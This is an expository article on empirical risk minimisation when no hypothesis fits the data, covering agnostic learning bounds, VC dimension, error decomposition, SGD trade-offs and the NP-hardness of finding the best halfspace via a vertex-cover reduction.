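# Empirical risk minimisation when no hypothesis fits the data: computational hardness and practical approximation

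## What empirical risk minimisation guarantees when no hypothesis is perfect

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) learns a classifier from examples by choosing, from a class of candidates fixed in advance, one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. With enough training data, this classifier is guaranteed to be close to the best in the class on fresh data, even when every candidate makes mistakes. But finding a classifier with the fewest training mistakes is intractable in general when no candidate fits the data perfectly, even for linear classifiers, which are about the simplest class in common use. Practical methods therefore minimise a different quantity, or minimise the number of mistakes only approximately, and it takes some work to find out how much worse the resulting classifiers are.

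### Examples, hypotheses and risk

An example is a pair (x, y). The input x might be a list of measurements from a medical scan, and the label y is +1 if the scan shows a certain abnormality and −1 if it does not. All examples, past and future, come independently from one fixed probability distribution that the learner does not know. A hypothesis h is a function that assigns a label to every input, and the hypothesis class H is the set of hypotheses under consideration.

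The risk of h, written R(h), is the probability that h mislabels a fresh example. Its empirical risk, R̂(h), is the fraction of the n training examples it mislabels. We can compute R̂(h) from the training data, but computing R(h) requires knowing the distribution. ERM outputs a hypothesis ĥ in H with the smallest empirical risk. We write opt for the smallest risk of any hypothesis in H.

A problem is realizable if some hypothesis in H has risk zero, and non-realizable otherwise. In *Lecture 3*, Krishnamurthy (2017) distinguishes two ways for a problem to be non-realizable. The labels may be partly random, so that identical inputs can have different labels, or they may follow a deterministic rule that H cannot express. Take inputs at the four corners of a square, all equally likely, with label +1 on one diagonal and −1 on the other. The labels have no noise, but no straight line separates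 the +1 corners from the −1 corners. A line can classify at most three corners correctly, so opt is 1/4 for straight lines.

Agnostic learning covers both situations by assuming nothing about the labels. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, chose the word "agnostic" because the algorithm's designer gives up the belief that a simple rule lies behind the data. They took much of the framework from David Haussler, who studied how many examples a learner needs, and used it to study how long a learner has to compute. Since zero risk may be impossible, success is measured relative to the best that H can achieve. An algorithm learns H agnostically if, for every distribution and every choice of two small numbers ε and δ, with probability at least 1 − δ it outputs a predictor whose risk is at most opt + ε. Its sample complexity is the number of examples it needs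 to do this. The two parameters come from Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which in its basic form assumes the realizable case. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, surveys the work that has developed from that model.

ERM is a proper learner, meaning that it must output a member of H. An improper learner may output any predictor, and H serves only as the benchmark for its error.

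Most of what follows concerns halfspaces, or linear classifiers. A halfspace has a weight vector w and a threshold t, and outputs the sign of w·x − t on input x. Its decision boundary is a line if the inputs are points in the plane, and a hyperplane in general. A halfspace is homogeneous if t = 0, which puts the boundary through the origin. Appending a constant coordinate 1 to every input turns any halfspace into a homogeneous one and increases the dimension by one. The margin of an example is its distance to the decision boundary, relative to the scale of the data. If all inputs have length at most 1 and w has length 1, the margin under a homogeneous halfspace is |w·x|.

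### The guarantee for a finite class

Suppose first that H is finite. The proof here follows Krishnamurthy.

Start with a single hypothesis h, fixed before anyone looks at the data. On each training example h is either wrong (count 1) or right (count 0), so R̂(h) is an average of n independent 0-or-1 variables, each with mean R(h). Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far such an average strays from its mean. For any α > 0,

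P( |R̂(h) − R(h)| > α ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nα²).

This does not apply directly to ĥ, because ĥ depends on the data. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up heads in all ten of ten tosses. But if we toss a thousand fair coins ten times each, it is more likely than not that at least one comes up heads every time. It would be a mistake to conclude that this coin is biased, because we picked it for its results. ERM picks ĥ in the same way, for its low error on the sample.

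The remedy is to control every hypothesis at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Hence

P( some h in H has |R̂(h) − R(h)| > α ) ≤ 2|H| exp(−2nα²),

where |H| is the number of hypotheses. Set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for α:

α = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) ).

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H has an empirical risk within α of its true risk. This property goes by the name of uniform convergence, and once it holds, chance plays no further part in the argument. Let g be a hypothesis in H with risk opt. Then

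R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + α ≤ R̂(g) + α ≤ R(g) + 2α = opt + 2α.

The step from R̂(ĥ) to R̂(g) holds because ĥ makes the fewest training mistakes of any hypothesis in H, including g. The steps that add α follow from uniform convergence. The argument holds even when H contains no perfect hypothesis.

Suppose there are a million hypotheses and 10,000 training examples, and we want 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05. Then ln(2|H|/δ) is the logarithm of 40 million, about 17.5, and α is √(17.5/20,000), or about 0.03. ERM's choice is therefore within about 0.06 of opt, so if the best hypothesis errs on 10% of fresh examples, the chosen one errs on at most about 16%. The size of the class matters little because α depends only on its logarithm. With the same data and confidence, α is about 0.014 for a single hypothesis and about 0.035 for a billion. Sample size matters more, but halving α still takes four times the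 data.

Solving 2α ≤ ε for n gives a sample complexity of 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε². Servedio states the classical bound for the realizable case, where (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. With the same million hypotheses and ε = 0.01, the first formula gives about 350,000 examples and the second about 1,700.

The gap is so large because one training mistake is enough to eliminate a bad hypothesis when a perfect one exists, but not otherwise. In the perfect case, a hypothesis with risk above ε makes no mistakes on n training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−εn). When even the best hypothesis makes mistakes, ERM has to distinguish between error rates of, say, 20% and 21%. Chance alone moves a measured error rate by roughly 1/√n, so the sample must grow like 1/ε² to resolve a difference of ε.

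### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

The formula containing |H| can't be applied directly to halfspaces, because there are infinitely many of them. One workaround is to count only the hypotheses a computer can store. As Krishnamurthy remarks, if each weight takes 64 bits, a hypothesis with k weights belongs to a class of at most 2^(64k) members, so ln|H| is at most about 44k. The rigorous approach replaces ln|H| with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the largest number d such that hypotheses in H produce all 2^d possible labellings of some set of d points. Lines in the plane can label the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they can't label any set of four points in all sixteen. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. In general, halfspaces on k-dimensional inputs have VC dimension k + 1, and homogeneous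 ones have VC dimension k.

For a class of VC dimension d, ERM satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(ĥ) ≤ opt + C √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / n )

for some universal constant C. Put differently, it needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, note that a matching lower bound holds even for improper learners, so over all distributions nothing beats ERM by more than a constant factor. In the realizable case the best possible figure is (d + log(1/δ))/ε, as Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, recounts. Oddly enough, ERM is not quite optimal in this easier setting. According to *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025), in the worst case it needs an additional factor of log(1/ε) on the term with d.

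Hanneke and colleagues show that when opt is small but not zero, ERM's excess over opt is at most of order √(opt · d · ln(1/opt) / n), plus a term that shrinks roughly like d/n. They also show that no proper learner can avoid the factor √ln(1/opt) in the worst case, though this factor is only about 2 when opt is 1%. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, remove it with an improper learner that attains the best possible rate at every value of opt, up to a constant (2·10⁸ in their theorem). Their result concerns the number of examples, and it does not provide a fast way to compute the learner, because the construction uses a cube with one corner for each of the 2ⁿ possible labellings of n sample points.

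Some non-realizable problems require fewer than order 1/ε² examples. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, study labels that follow a definite rule outside H, like the diagonal pattern on the square. If the VC dimension is fixed and no two hypotheses in H disagree on more than K points, about K^(1/3)/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, for a learner that combines ERM with memorising the training examples. But two halfspaces on real-valued inputs can disagree on infinitely many points, and for classes like that the 1/ε² lower bound holds even when the labels contain no noise.

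### Why an approximate minimiser is enough

The inequalities that led to opt + 2α leave room for an algorithm that misses the exact minimum. Suppose it returns some h̃ in H whose empirical risk is at most R̂(ĥ) + τ. Then, whenever uniform convergence holds,

R(h̃) ≤ R̂(h̃) + α ≤ R̂(ĥ) + τ + α ≤ R̂(g) + τ + α ≤ opt + τ + 2α.

An optimisation error of τ on the sample adds at most τ to the bound. Optimisation error is one of three parts of a learner's total error, along with estimation error, which comes from the finite sample, and approximation error, which comes from the choice of H. In the example with a million hypotheses, an algorithm that makes 100 more mistakes than necessary on the 10,000 training examples has τ = 0.01, and the guarantee worsens from about 0.06 to about 0.07. Removing those 100 mistakes is rarely worth a long computation. An error of τ = 0.2 would weaken the guarantee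 much more, and a larger sample would not fix this because it shrinks α but not τ.

"Close enough" to the true minimiser therefore means that τ is small in absolute terms compared with the desired accuracy. A good approximation ratio does not guarantee this. An algorithm that makes at most twice the minimum number of mistakes is excellent when the minimum is 1% of the sample, but when the minimum is 25%, the guarantee is only an error of at most 50%, which is no better than the expected error of a coin flip.

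Conversely, if some h̃ in H has risk at most opt + ε, uniform convergence implies that its empirical risk is at most R̂(ĥ) + ε + 2α. So a proper learner that predicts nearly as well as the best hypothesis also nearly minimises the training error, whatever its method.

### When a perfect halfspace exists

For halfspaces, ERM is easy in the realizable case. A halfspace classifies (x, y) correctly when y(w·x − t) > 0, so each training example gives a linear inequality in the unknowns w and t. Finding values that satisfy all of these inequalities is a linear programming problem, which known algorithms solve efficiently, as Servedio explains. Any solution makes no training mistakes and therefore minimises empirical risk.

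The Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s, is simpler still. We first make the halfspaces homogeneous with the constant-coordinate trick and scale the inputs to length at most 1. The algorithm starts with w = 0 and cycles through the examples. Whenever w gets an example wrong, meaning y(w·x) ≤ 0, the algorithm replaces w with w + yx. It stops after a full pass without a mistake.

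Suppose some vector u of length 1 separates the data with margin γ, so that y(u·x) ≥ γ for every example. Then the Perceptron makes at most 1/γ² mistakes before it stops, and the proof takes only a few lines. Each update raises u·w by y(u·x), which is at least γ, so after M updates u·w ≥ Mγ. Meanwhile w cannot grow fast. An update changes its squared length from ‖w‖² to

‖w‖² + 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖².

The term 2y(w·x) is at most zero because updates happen only on mistakes, and the term ‖x‖² is at most 1. So after M updates, ‖w‖² ≤ M. Since u has length 1, u·w is at most ‖w‖, so Mγ ≤ √M and therefore M ≤ 1/γ².

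With a margin of 0.05, the Perceptron makes at most 400 updates, regardless of the number of examples or the dimension. It can be slow when the margin is tiny. Servedio mentions halfspaces on k binary inputs that need integer weights with a total size of around 2^(k log k). The Perceptron adds or subtracts one input vector at a time, so it would take exponentially many updates to reach such weights. Linear programming does not have this problem.

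Both methods fail when no halfspace classifies every training example correctly. The linear program has no solution, and we can't tell from this alone which inequalities to drop. The Perceptron never completes a pass without a mistake, so it never stops. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Sridharan similarly note in *Learning Kernel-Based Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss* that learning takes polynomial time when the data are separable with a margin, but is much harder when they are not.

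If we knew which examples the best halfspace misclassifies, we could discard them and run linear programming on the rest. Searching for them by brute force is infeasible, because if the best halfspace errs on 1,000 of 10,000 examples, the number of ways to choose which 1,000 to discard has about 1,400 digits. In low dimensions, a computer can instead try every way a halfspace can split the examples. Lines split n points in the plane in only about n² ways, but in k dimensions the count grows like n^k, which is too many to try with a hundred features.

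### Polynomial time, reductions and NP-hardness

Complexity theory calls a problem intractable if no algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input size n. When n is 300, an algorithm that takes n² steps takes 90,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps takes more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Trying all n^k halfspaces does not take polynomial time, because the dimension k is part of the input and the exponent grows with it.

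NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. For many of these problems, nobody knows a fast way to find a solution. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast translation of every instance of A into an instance of B, such that a solution to the B instance yields a solution to the A instance. A fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has found one despite decades of search.

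Kearns and colleagues reduce minimum set cover to agnostic learning of conjunctions, a very simple class, and the core of the reduction is an ERM problem. Minimum set cover is the NP-hard problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a given collection so that together they contain every object. A conjunction outputs +1 when every variable on some chosen list equals 1, and −1 otherwise. As an example, suppose there are three objects and the sets A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {1, 3}, with one variable for each set.

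- Every object becomes an example with label −1, with a 0 for each set that contains the object and a 1 elsewhere. Object 1 becomes A = 0, B = 1, C = 0.
- Every set becomes an example with label +1, with a 0 for that set alone. Set A becomes A = 0, B = 1, C = 1.

Repeat the object examples so often that a mistake on any of them never pays. The best conjunction must then output −1 on all of them, which happens only if the sets on its list cover every object. Each set on the list costs exactly one mistake, on that set's own example. The list A, B covers everything and makes two mistakes, and no single set would do. The conjunction with the fewest mistakes is a smallest cover, so anyone who could always find the former quickly could also find the latter. (If conjunctions may also negate variables, a heavily repeated all-ones example with label +1 makes negation too expensive.)

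In this construction the labels come from a short formula, and Kearns and colleagues point out that finding the best simple approximation to the formula stays hard even for a learner that already has it. The difficulty is therefore more in optimisation than in learning.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm, no method for an NP-hard problem is both fast and correct on every dataset, but the datasets people meet in practice may be easier. Whether ERM is hard also depends on the hypothesis class. It is NP-hard for halfspaces in high dimension, but for step functions of a single real variable, Kearns and colleagues find the exact minimiser in polynomial time by dynamic programming, which builds the best fit with j steps from the best fits with j − 1.

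Kearns and colleagues use another reduction to show that a proper learner cannot do well on fresh data without solving the search problem. They take any dataset of m examples and let the "unknown" distribution be a uniform random draw from it. The risk of a hypothesis is then its fraction of mistakes on the dataset, which is always a multiple of 1/m. With ε set below 1/m, an agnostic learner for H returns, with high probability, a member of H whose risk is less than 1/m above the minimum. Since risks can differ only by multiples of 1/m, this hypothesis is an exact minimiser. A fast proper agnostic learner would therefore be a fast, though randomised, algorithm for ERM on every dataset.

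In the other direction, uniform convergence turns any fast minimiser into a fast agnostic learner. However, the search for a minimiser can be computationally infeasible even when the sample size is modest. Servedio's example is the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can be learned from a polynomial number of examples by brute-force search through all the circuits. The bound opt + 2α holds for ĥ however it is found, but the proof gives no method for finding it.

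## How approximation error creates the problem and trades against the other errors

ERM can come within 2α of opt and still predict badly, because opt itself may be large. To see where opt comes from, compare it with the smallest risk that any predictor could achieve, inside H or outside it. Write η(x) for the probability that an example with input x has the label +1. The best possible prediction at x is the likelier label, which is wrong with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). Averaging over inputs gives the Bayes risk,

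R* = E[ min(η(x), 1 − η(x)) ].

No amount of data or computing can push the risk below R*, hence its other name, irreducible error. With ĥ for ERM's choice, as before, and h̃ for the hypothesis that the algorithm actually returns,

R(h̃) = R* + [opt − R*] + [R(ĥ) − opt] + [R(h̃) − R(ĥ)].

The three brackets are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. The approximation error depends only on H and the distribution, so more data does not change it. The optimisation error can be negative, since a hypothesis that fits the sample slightly worse may predict better. If h̃ comes within τ of the minimum on the sample, the earlier bound still limits the sum of the estimation and optimisation errors to 2α + τ.

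Textbooks differ on whether approximation error includes R*. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) measures it from the Bayes risk, as here, while Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) includes R*, which makes approximation error equal to opt. Many people also call approximation error "bias" and estimation error "variance". The two pairs behave similarly, but *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that they are not the same quantities.

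### Noisy labels and classes that are too small

A problem can be non-realizable because the labels are noisy, which raises R*, or because the class is too small to express the rule behind the labels, which raises the approximation error. In slides for a machine learning course at Caltech, Yaser Abu-Mostafa calls the part of the rule that H can't capture "deterministic noise". Unlike ordinary noise, it depends on H and is fixed for a given x. On a finite sample it does similar damage, because the learner tries to fit it.

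A learner generally can't tell from the sample whether it faces label noise or approximation error. Suppose there are a trillion equally likely inputs and a halfspace g in a modest number of dimensions. In the first case, each time an example is drawn, its label disagrees with g with probability 20%, independently of everything else. R* is then 20% and the approximation error is zero. In the second case, each input's label is drawn once in the same way, before learning begins, and never changes. R* is then zero and nearly all of the 20% is approximation error, since no other halfspace does appreciably better than g.

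A sample of 10,000 examples has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing a repeated input. Without repeats, the disagreements with g are 10,000 independent tosses of the same coin in both cases. The samples then have the same distribution, so no algorithm can tell the cases apart, however long it runs.

Identical inputs with different labels would show that noise prevents a perfect fit, but real-valued measurements rarely repeat exactly. Even when they do, the noise may come from a variable that nobody measured. Two patients with identical scans but different diagnoses might differ in a blood test that is missing from the data.

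ERM's guarantee is the same in both cases. The distinction matters when deciding whether to enlarge the class, because a larger class can reduce approximation error but not R*.

### The XOR example

The diagonal pattern on the corners of a square goes by the name XOR, for "exclusive or". Put the corners at (±1, ±1) and let the label be y = x₁·x₂, so that (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) have label +1 and the other two corners have label −1. Suppose a halfspace with weights w₁, w₂ and threshold t classified all four correctly. The two positive corners would require

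w₁ + w₂ − t > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ − t > 0,

and adding these gives t < 0. The two negative corners would require

w₁ − w₂ − t < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ − t < 0,

and adding these gives t > 0, a contradiction. So every halfspace makes at least one mistake. The halfspace that outputs the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1 makes exactly one, at (−1, −1).

Course notes from Oregon State University add a third feature, x₃ = x₁·x₂. The corners become (1, 1, 1), (−1, −1, 1), (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1), and the plane x₃ = 0 separates them. The Perceptron would cycle forever on the original points, but on the new ones, taken in the order listed, it stops after two updates. The first, at (1, 1, 1), gives w = (1, 1, 1), and the second, at (−1, −1, 1), gives w = (0, 0, 2), which classifies all four points correctly. In the original plane, the decision boundary consists of the two coordinate axes, which no single line can produce.

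The extra feature cannot remove error caused by label noise. Suppose all four corners in the example are equally likely and each label is flipped with probability 10% each time an example is drawn. Then R* is 0.1. The best halfspace errs 10% of the time at three corners and 90% of the time at the fourth, so opt is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.3 and the approximation error is 0.2. If a poor optimiser returned a halfspace with two corners wrong, its risk would be 0.5, and with plenty of data the extra 0.2 would all be optimisation error. Adding x₁·x₂ lowers opt to 0.1 and the approximation error to zero. The problem is still not realizable, and a large sample is still not separable because it has both labels at every corner.

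### What a larger class costs

The same trick works in general. Take all products of the original inputs up to some degree r as features, and learn a halfspace over these. For k inputs, the number of features, counting the constant, is the binomial coefficient

C(k + r, r) = (k + r)! / (k! r!).

With two inputs and degree 2 there are six: x₁², x₂², x₁x₂, x₁, x₂ and 1. *Foundations of Machine Learning* uses this expansion for XOR, where x₁² and x₂² are constant and only x₁x₂ helps. For larger k the count climbs quickly, and since it equals the VC dimension of the expanded class, the number of examples that the general bound asks for climbs in proportion. For 100 inputs:

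| Degree r | Features | Examples needed, relative to r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1 |
| 2 | 5,151 | 51 |
| 3 | 176,851 | 1,751 |
| 4 | 4,598,126 | about 45,500 |

The expanded class contains every original halfspace, so opt cannot rise. If the sample becomes separable, linear programming finds a perfect fit in time polynomial in the number of features. If the sample is also much larger than the number of features, the perfect fit is guaranteed to have low risk, perhaps lower than that of any halfspace over the original inputs. In this favourable case, a few extra features make an intractable search easy and add little estimation error.

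But enough features will separate any sample without repeated inputs, even one with coin tosses for labels. On a line, a polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through any n prescribed values. A perfect fit of this kind is evidence of nothing. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of a class whose best hypothesis errs on a quarter of fresh examples, and a training set smaller than the VC dimension: ERM makes no training mistakes at all. Feature expansion can therefore replace a hard minimisation problem with an easy one whose answer is worthless. At intermediate degrees, where the sample is still not separable, the learner faces the original search problem again in more dimensions. (Polynomial regression, which comes later, uses the same features but minimises a different quantity.)

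In practice, one picks the degree by comparing errors on held-out data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David fit polynomials of degree 2, 3 and 10 to the same training points. The training error falls as the degree rises, but degree 3 has the lowest error of the three on fresh points. The comparison needs few held-out examples, because choosing among a few trained predictors is ERM over a small finite class. With ten candidate classifiers, 2,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the finite-class formula gives α ≈ 0.04, regardless of how many features the candidates use.

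A classifier with a large margin can need fewer examples than its number of features suggests. *Foundations of Machine Learning* mentions document classifiers that use every sequence of three words as a feature, which for a vocabulary of 100,000 words means 10¹⁵ features. Some error bounds for large-margin classifiers depend on the margin and the sample size but not on the dimension, so a classifier with this many features can still succeed if its margin is large. It also doesn't have to list the features, because many linear methods need only inner products between examples. A kernel is a function that computes these inner products directly. For suitably scaled polynomial features of degree up to r, the kernel is (x·x′ + c)^r, where c is a positive constant. With 100 inputs and degree 4, this takes about a hundred multiplications instead of 4.6 million. But adding features may not produce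 a large margin, and for some classes of small VC dimension, every embedding into a feature space leaves margins too small to give useful bounds.

Large neural networks have far more parameters than the trade-off between approximation and estimation error would seem to allow. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that the trade-off rests on upper bounds on the error, so it doesn't prove that these networks can't learn.

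### Dividing a computing budget among the errors

So far optimisation error has looked like a defect to remove. Bottou and Bousquet (2008), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, treat it as something to buy and sell. A learner chooses the class H, the number n of examples to use and the accuracy τ of the minimisation, so as to

minimise approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error,

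subject to n ≤ n_max and computing time ≤ T_max.

A larger hypothesis class lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error and usually the computation time. More examples lower the estimation error but take more time to process. A looser tolerance τ saves time but raises the optimisation error.

Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale if data are the bottleneck and large-scale if time is. In a small-scale problem, there is time to make τ negligible, so only the class remains to be chosen. In a large-scale problem, minimising more precisely leaves less time for new examples. *Stop Wasting My Gradients* (2015) describes the same choice as one between processing new examples and revisiting old ones.

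For a fixed class with d weights, Bottou and Bousquet bound the sum of the estimation and optimisation errors by a constant times

τ + √(d/n).

Once τ is well below √(d/n), reducing τ further hardly changes the total. In the earlier example with a million hypotheses and 10,000 examples, the statistical part of the guarantee was about 0.06. Reducing τ from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the total from 0.061 to 0.0601. Using four times as many examples, with τ still at 0.001, lowers the total to about 0.031.

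This changes which algorithm is best. Gradient descent computes the slope of the average training loss over all n examples and moves the weights a small step downhill. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks one training example at random, takes a step downhill on that example's loss alone, and shrinks its steps over time. A gradient descent step costs n times as much, but it's a far better step. The comparison by Bottou and Bousquet, up to constant factors, is this:

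| | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | nd | d |
| Steps to reach accuracy τ | κ log(1/τ) | νκ²/τ |
| Time to reach accuracy τ | ndκ log(1/τ) | dνκ²/τ |
| Time to bring estimation plus optimisation error to ε | d²κ log²(1/ε) / ε^(1/β) | dνκ²/ε |

Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the training loss at its minimum, and ν measures how much the gradients of single examples vary there. The estimation error shrinks roughly like (d/n)^β, where β lies between 1/2 and 1. The last row follows from the one above it by setting τ to about ε and taking just enough examples, roughly d/ε^(1/β), to bring the estimation error down to ε as well.

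SGD is a much worse optimiser than gradient descent. To gain another decimal digit of accuracy on the training loss, gradient descent needs a fixed number of extra steps, while SGD needs ten times as many steps as before. But SGD does better on fresh data. When β is 1/2, reducing ε tenfold takes more than a hundred times the computation with gradient descent, and only ten times with SGD. The computation SGD needs doesn't depend on the number of training examples, so with a large enough dataset it may reach its target before it has used every example once. Using second derivatives as well improves the constants and logarithms but not the power of ε.

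*The Tradeoffs of Large-Scale Learning*, an expanded chapter by Bottou and Bousquet, adds experiments with linear classifiers trained to recognise one category of news document. The training set had 781,265 documents and 47,152 features. With the hinge loss, a convex stand-in for the error count, the solver SVMLight took 23,642 seconds (over six and a half hours) and had a test error of 6.02%. SVMPerf took 66 seconds and had an error of 6.03%, while SGD took 1.4 seconds and had an error of 6.02%. With the logistic loss, another convex stand-in, making τ ten times smaller raised the running time of the optimiser TRON from 30 to 44 seconds but left its test error at about 5.7%. SGD matched that error in 2.3 seconds.

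Bottou and Bousquet also limited a batch optimiser to one second. The resulting model predicted much better when trained on a random 30,000 of the documents than on all of them, though they had no rule for choosing the best subset size in advance. On another task, splitting sentences into phrases, SGD ended with a slightly higher training loss than the standard optimiser (9,098 against 9,042) but scored the same on test sentences and took about an eighth of the time.

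### When the optimiser cannot reach every accuracy

All of this assumes that the optimiser could reach any accuracy given enough time. Bottou and Bousquet assume a loss that is smooth and convex in the weights. A function is convex if the straight segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck at a local minimum with a higher loss than the global one.

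The error count is not convex. For a single example with x = 1 and label +1, and a homogeneous halfspace with one weight w, the number of mistakes is 1 when w is negative and 0 when w is positive. At w = −2 the gradient is zero, so gradient descent does not move.

A better algorithm can't be expected to achieve the running times in the table for the error count either. As in the reduction by Kearns and colleagues, an accuracy finer than 1/n on the error count requires an exact minimiser. If either formula for the time to reach accuracy τ held for the error count, with κ and ν of moderate size, setting τ = 1/(2n) would give a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem. The advice to stop optimising once τ is comparable to the estimation error is sound, but an algorithm minimising the error count may be unable to reach that accuracy.

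SGD's running time of order 1/ε also depends on replacing the error count with a convex loss. The curvature of the convex loss at its minimum makes this rate possible. The rate could not hold for the error count in general, because agnostic learning needs on the order of 1/ε² examples in the worst case and SGD looks at only one per step. In the news experiment, SGD and SVMLight agree because both come close to minimising the hinge loss. They would agree just as closely even if some other halfspace misclassified only 4% of the documents.

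Most theory leaves out the optimisation error. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two established lines of analysis for neural networks, one that limits the size of the network and one that limits the size of its weights. Both set the optimisation error to zero. The review's guarantees for all three errors together rely on networks with a special parallel structure and on a particular version of gradient descent. Its main examples are regression and differential equations, which do not involve minimising the number of misclassified examples.

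Not knowing the optimisation error also makes a bad result harder to diagnose. Suppose a trained halfspace gets 30% of a large training set wrong. If it is the exact minimiser, opt can't be much below 30%, because the best hypothesis in the class makes at least as many mistakes on the sample, and its error there is close to its risk. The natural remedy would be more features or a different class. But if a heuristic produced the halfspace, opt might be 5%, and the class might be fine. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David warn that when ERM is computationally hard, it can be difficult to know how far a heuristic's output is from the minimiser. With a convex loss, one can check conditions that hold only at the minimum. With the error count, one can rerun the heuristic from other random starting points, which may find a better halfspace but can't show that none exists.

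## Why finding the best halfspace, or one close to it, is NP-hard

Finding a halfspace with the fewest training mistakes is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can show on every dataset that a halfspace is the best available unless P = NP. The proof turns any graph into a set of labelled points and uses only the fact that the average of two negative numbers is negative.

### A reduction from vertex cover

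A graph consists of vertices and edges that each join two vertices. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that contains at least one end of every edge. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that finding the smallest vertex cover is NP-hard.

We turn a graph with k vertices into a dataset whose inputs have k coordinates, one for each vertex. Let e_v be the input with 1 in the coordinate for vertex v and 0 everywhere else.

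- Every vertex v becomes the example e_v with label −1.
- Every edge between u and v becomes the example (e_u + e_v)/2, the midpoint of e_u and e_v, with label +1.

The fewest mistakes any halfspace makes on this dataset is exactly the size of the smallest vertex cover.

To see that it is no larger, let C be a vertex cover. Take the threshold t = 0, and give weight 2 to every vertex in C and weight −1 to every other vertex. On the input e_v, w·x is the weight of v, so the halfspace is right on the vertices outside C and wrong on those in C. At the midpoint of an edge, w·x is the average of the weights at its two ends. At least one end is in C, so this average is at least (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2. The halfspace is therefore right on every midpoint and makes |C| mistakes in total.

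To see that it is no smaller, take any halfspace, with weights w and threshold t, that makes m mistakes. Build a set C from every vertex whose example the halfspace gets wrong and one end of every edge whose example it gets wrong. If C failed to cover the edge between u and v, the halfspace would be right on e_u, e_v and their midpoint, so w·x − t would be negative at e_u and e_v but positive at the midpoint. This is impossible, because the value at the midpoint is the average of the values at the two ends. So C is a vertex cover, and it has at most m vertices because each mistake adds at most one.

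In the simplest interesting case the graph is a triangle. It gives six points, shown here with the halfspace that comes from the cover {1, 2}:

| Input | Label | w·x for w = (2, 2, −1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 2 | wrong |
| (0, 1, 0) | −1 | 2 | wrong |
| (0, 0, 1) | −1 | −1 | right |
| (½, ½, 0) | +1 | 2 | right |
| (½, 0, ½) | +1 | ½ | right |
| (0, ½, ½) | +1 | ½ | right |

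The coordinates of each point sum to 1, so all six points lie in one plane. They are the corners of a triangle, labelled negative, and the midpoints of its sides, labelled positive. Every halfspace misclassifies at least two of them. If it classifies all three corners correctly, it misclassifies all three midpoints. If it misclassifies exactly one corner, it also misclassifies the midpoint between the other two. Otherwise, it misclassifies at least two corners.

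A computer can quickly write down the dataset for any graph, so a fast ERM algorithm for halfspaces would find smallest vertex covers fast. Restricting ERM to homogeneous halfspaces would not make the problem easy, since the halfspace built from a cover has t = 0. By the argument of Kearns and colleagues, a fast proper agnostic learner for halfspaces would also give a fast randomised algorithm for vertex cover. These results concern the worst case, and exact solvers handle many datasets of moderate size.

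Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket (2017), in *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds*, credit the hardness result to Johnson and Preparata, who published it in 1978 as a theorem about hemispheres. If we replace each example (x, y) with the vector yx, a homogeneous halfspace with normal vector w classifies the example correctly exactly when w·(yx) > 0, so ERM amounts to finding the hemisphere that contains the most vectors. In 1995, Höffgen, Simon and Van Horn studied the problem as the training of a single artificial neuron and proved that even approximating the minimum error is hard.

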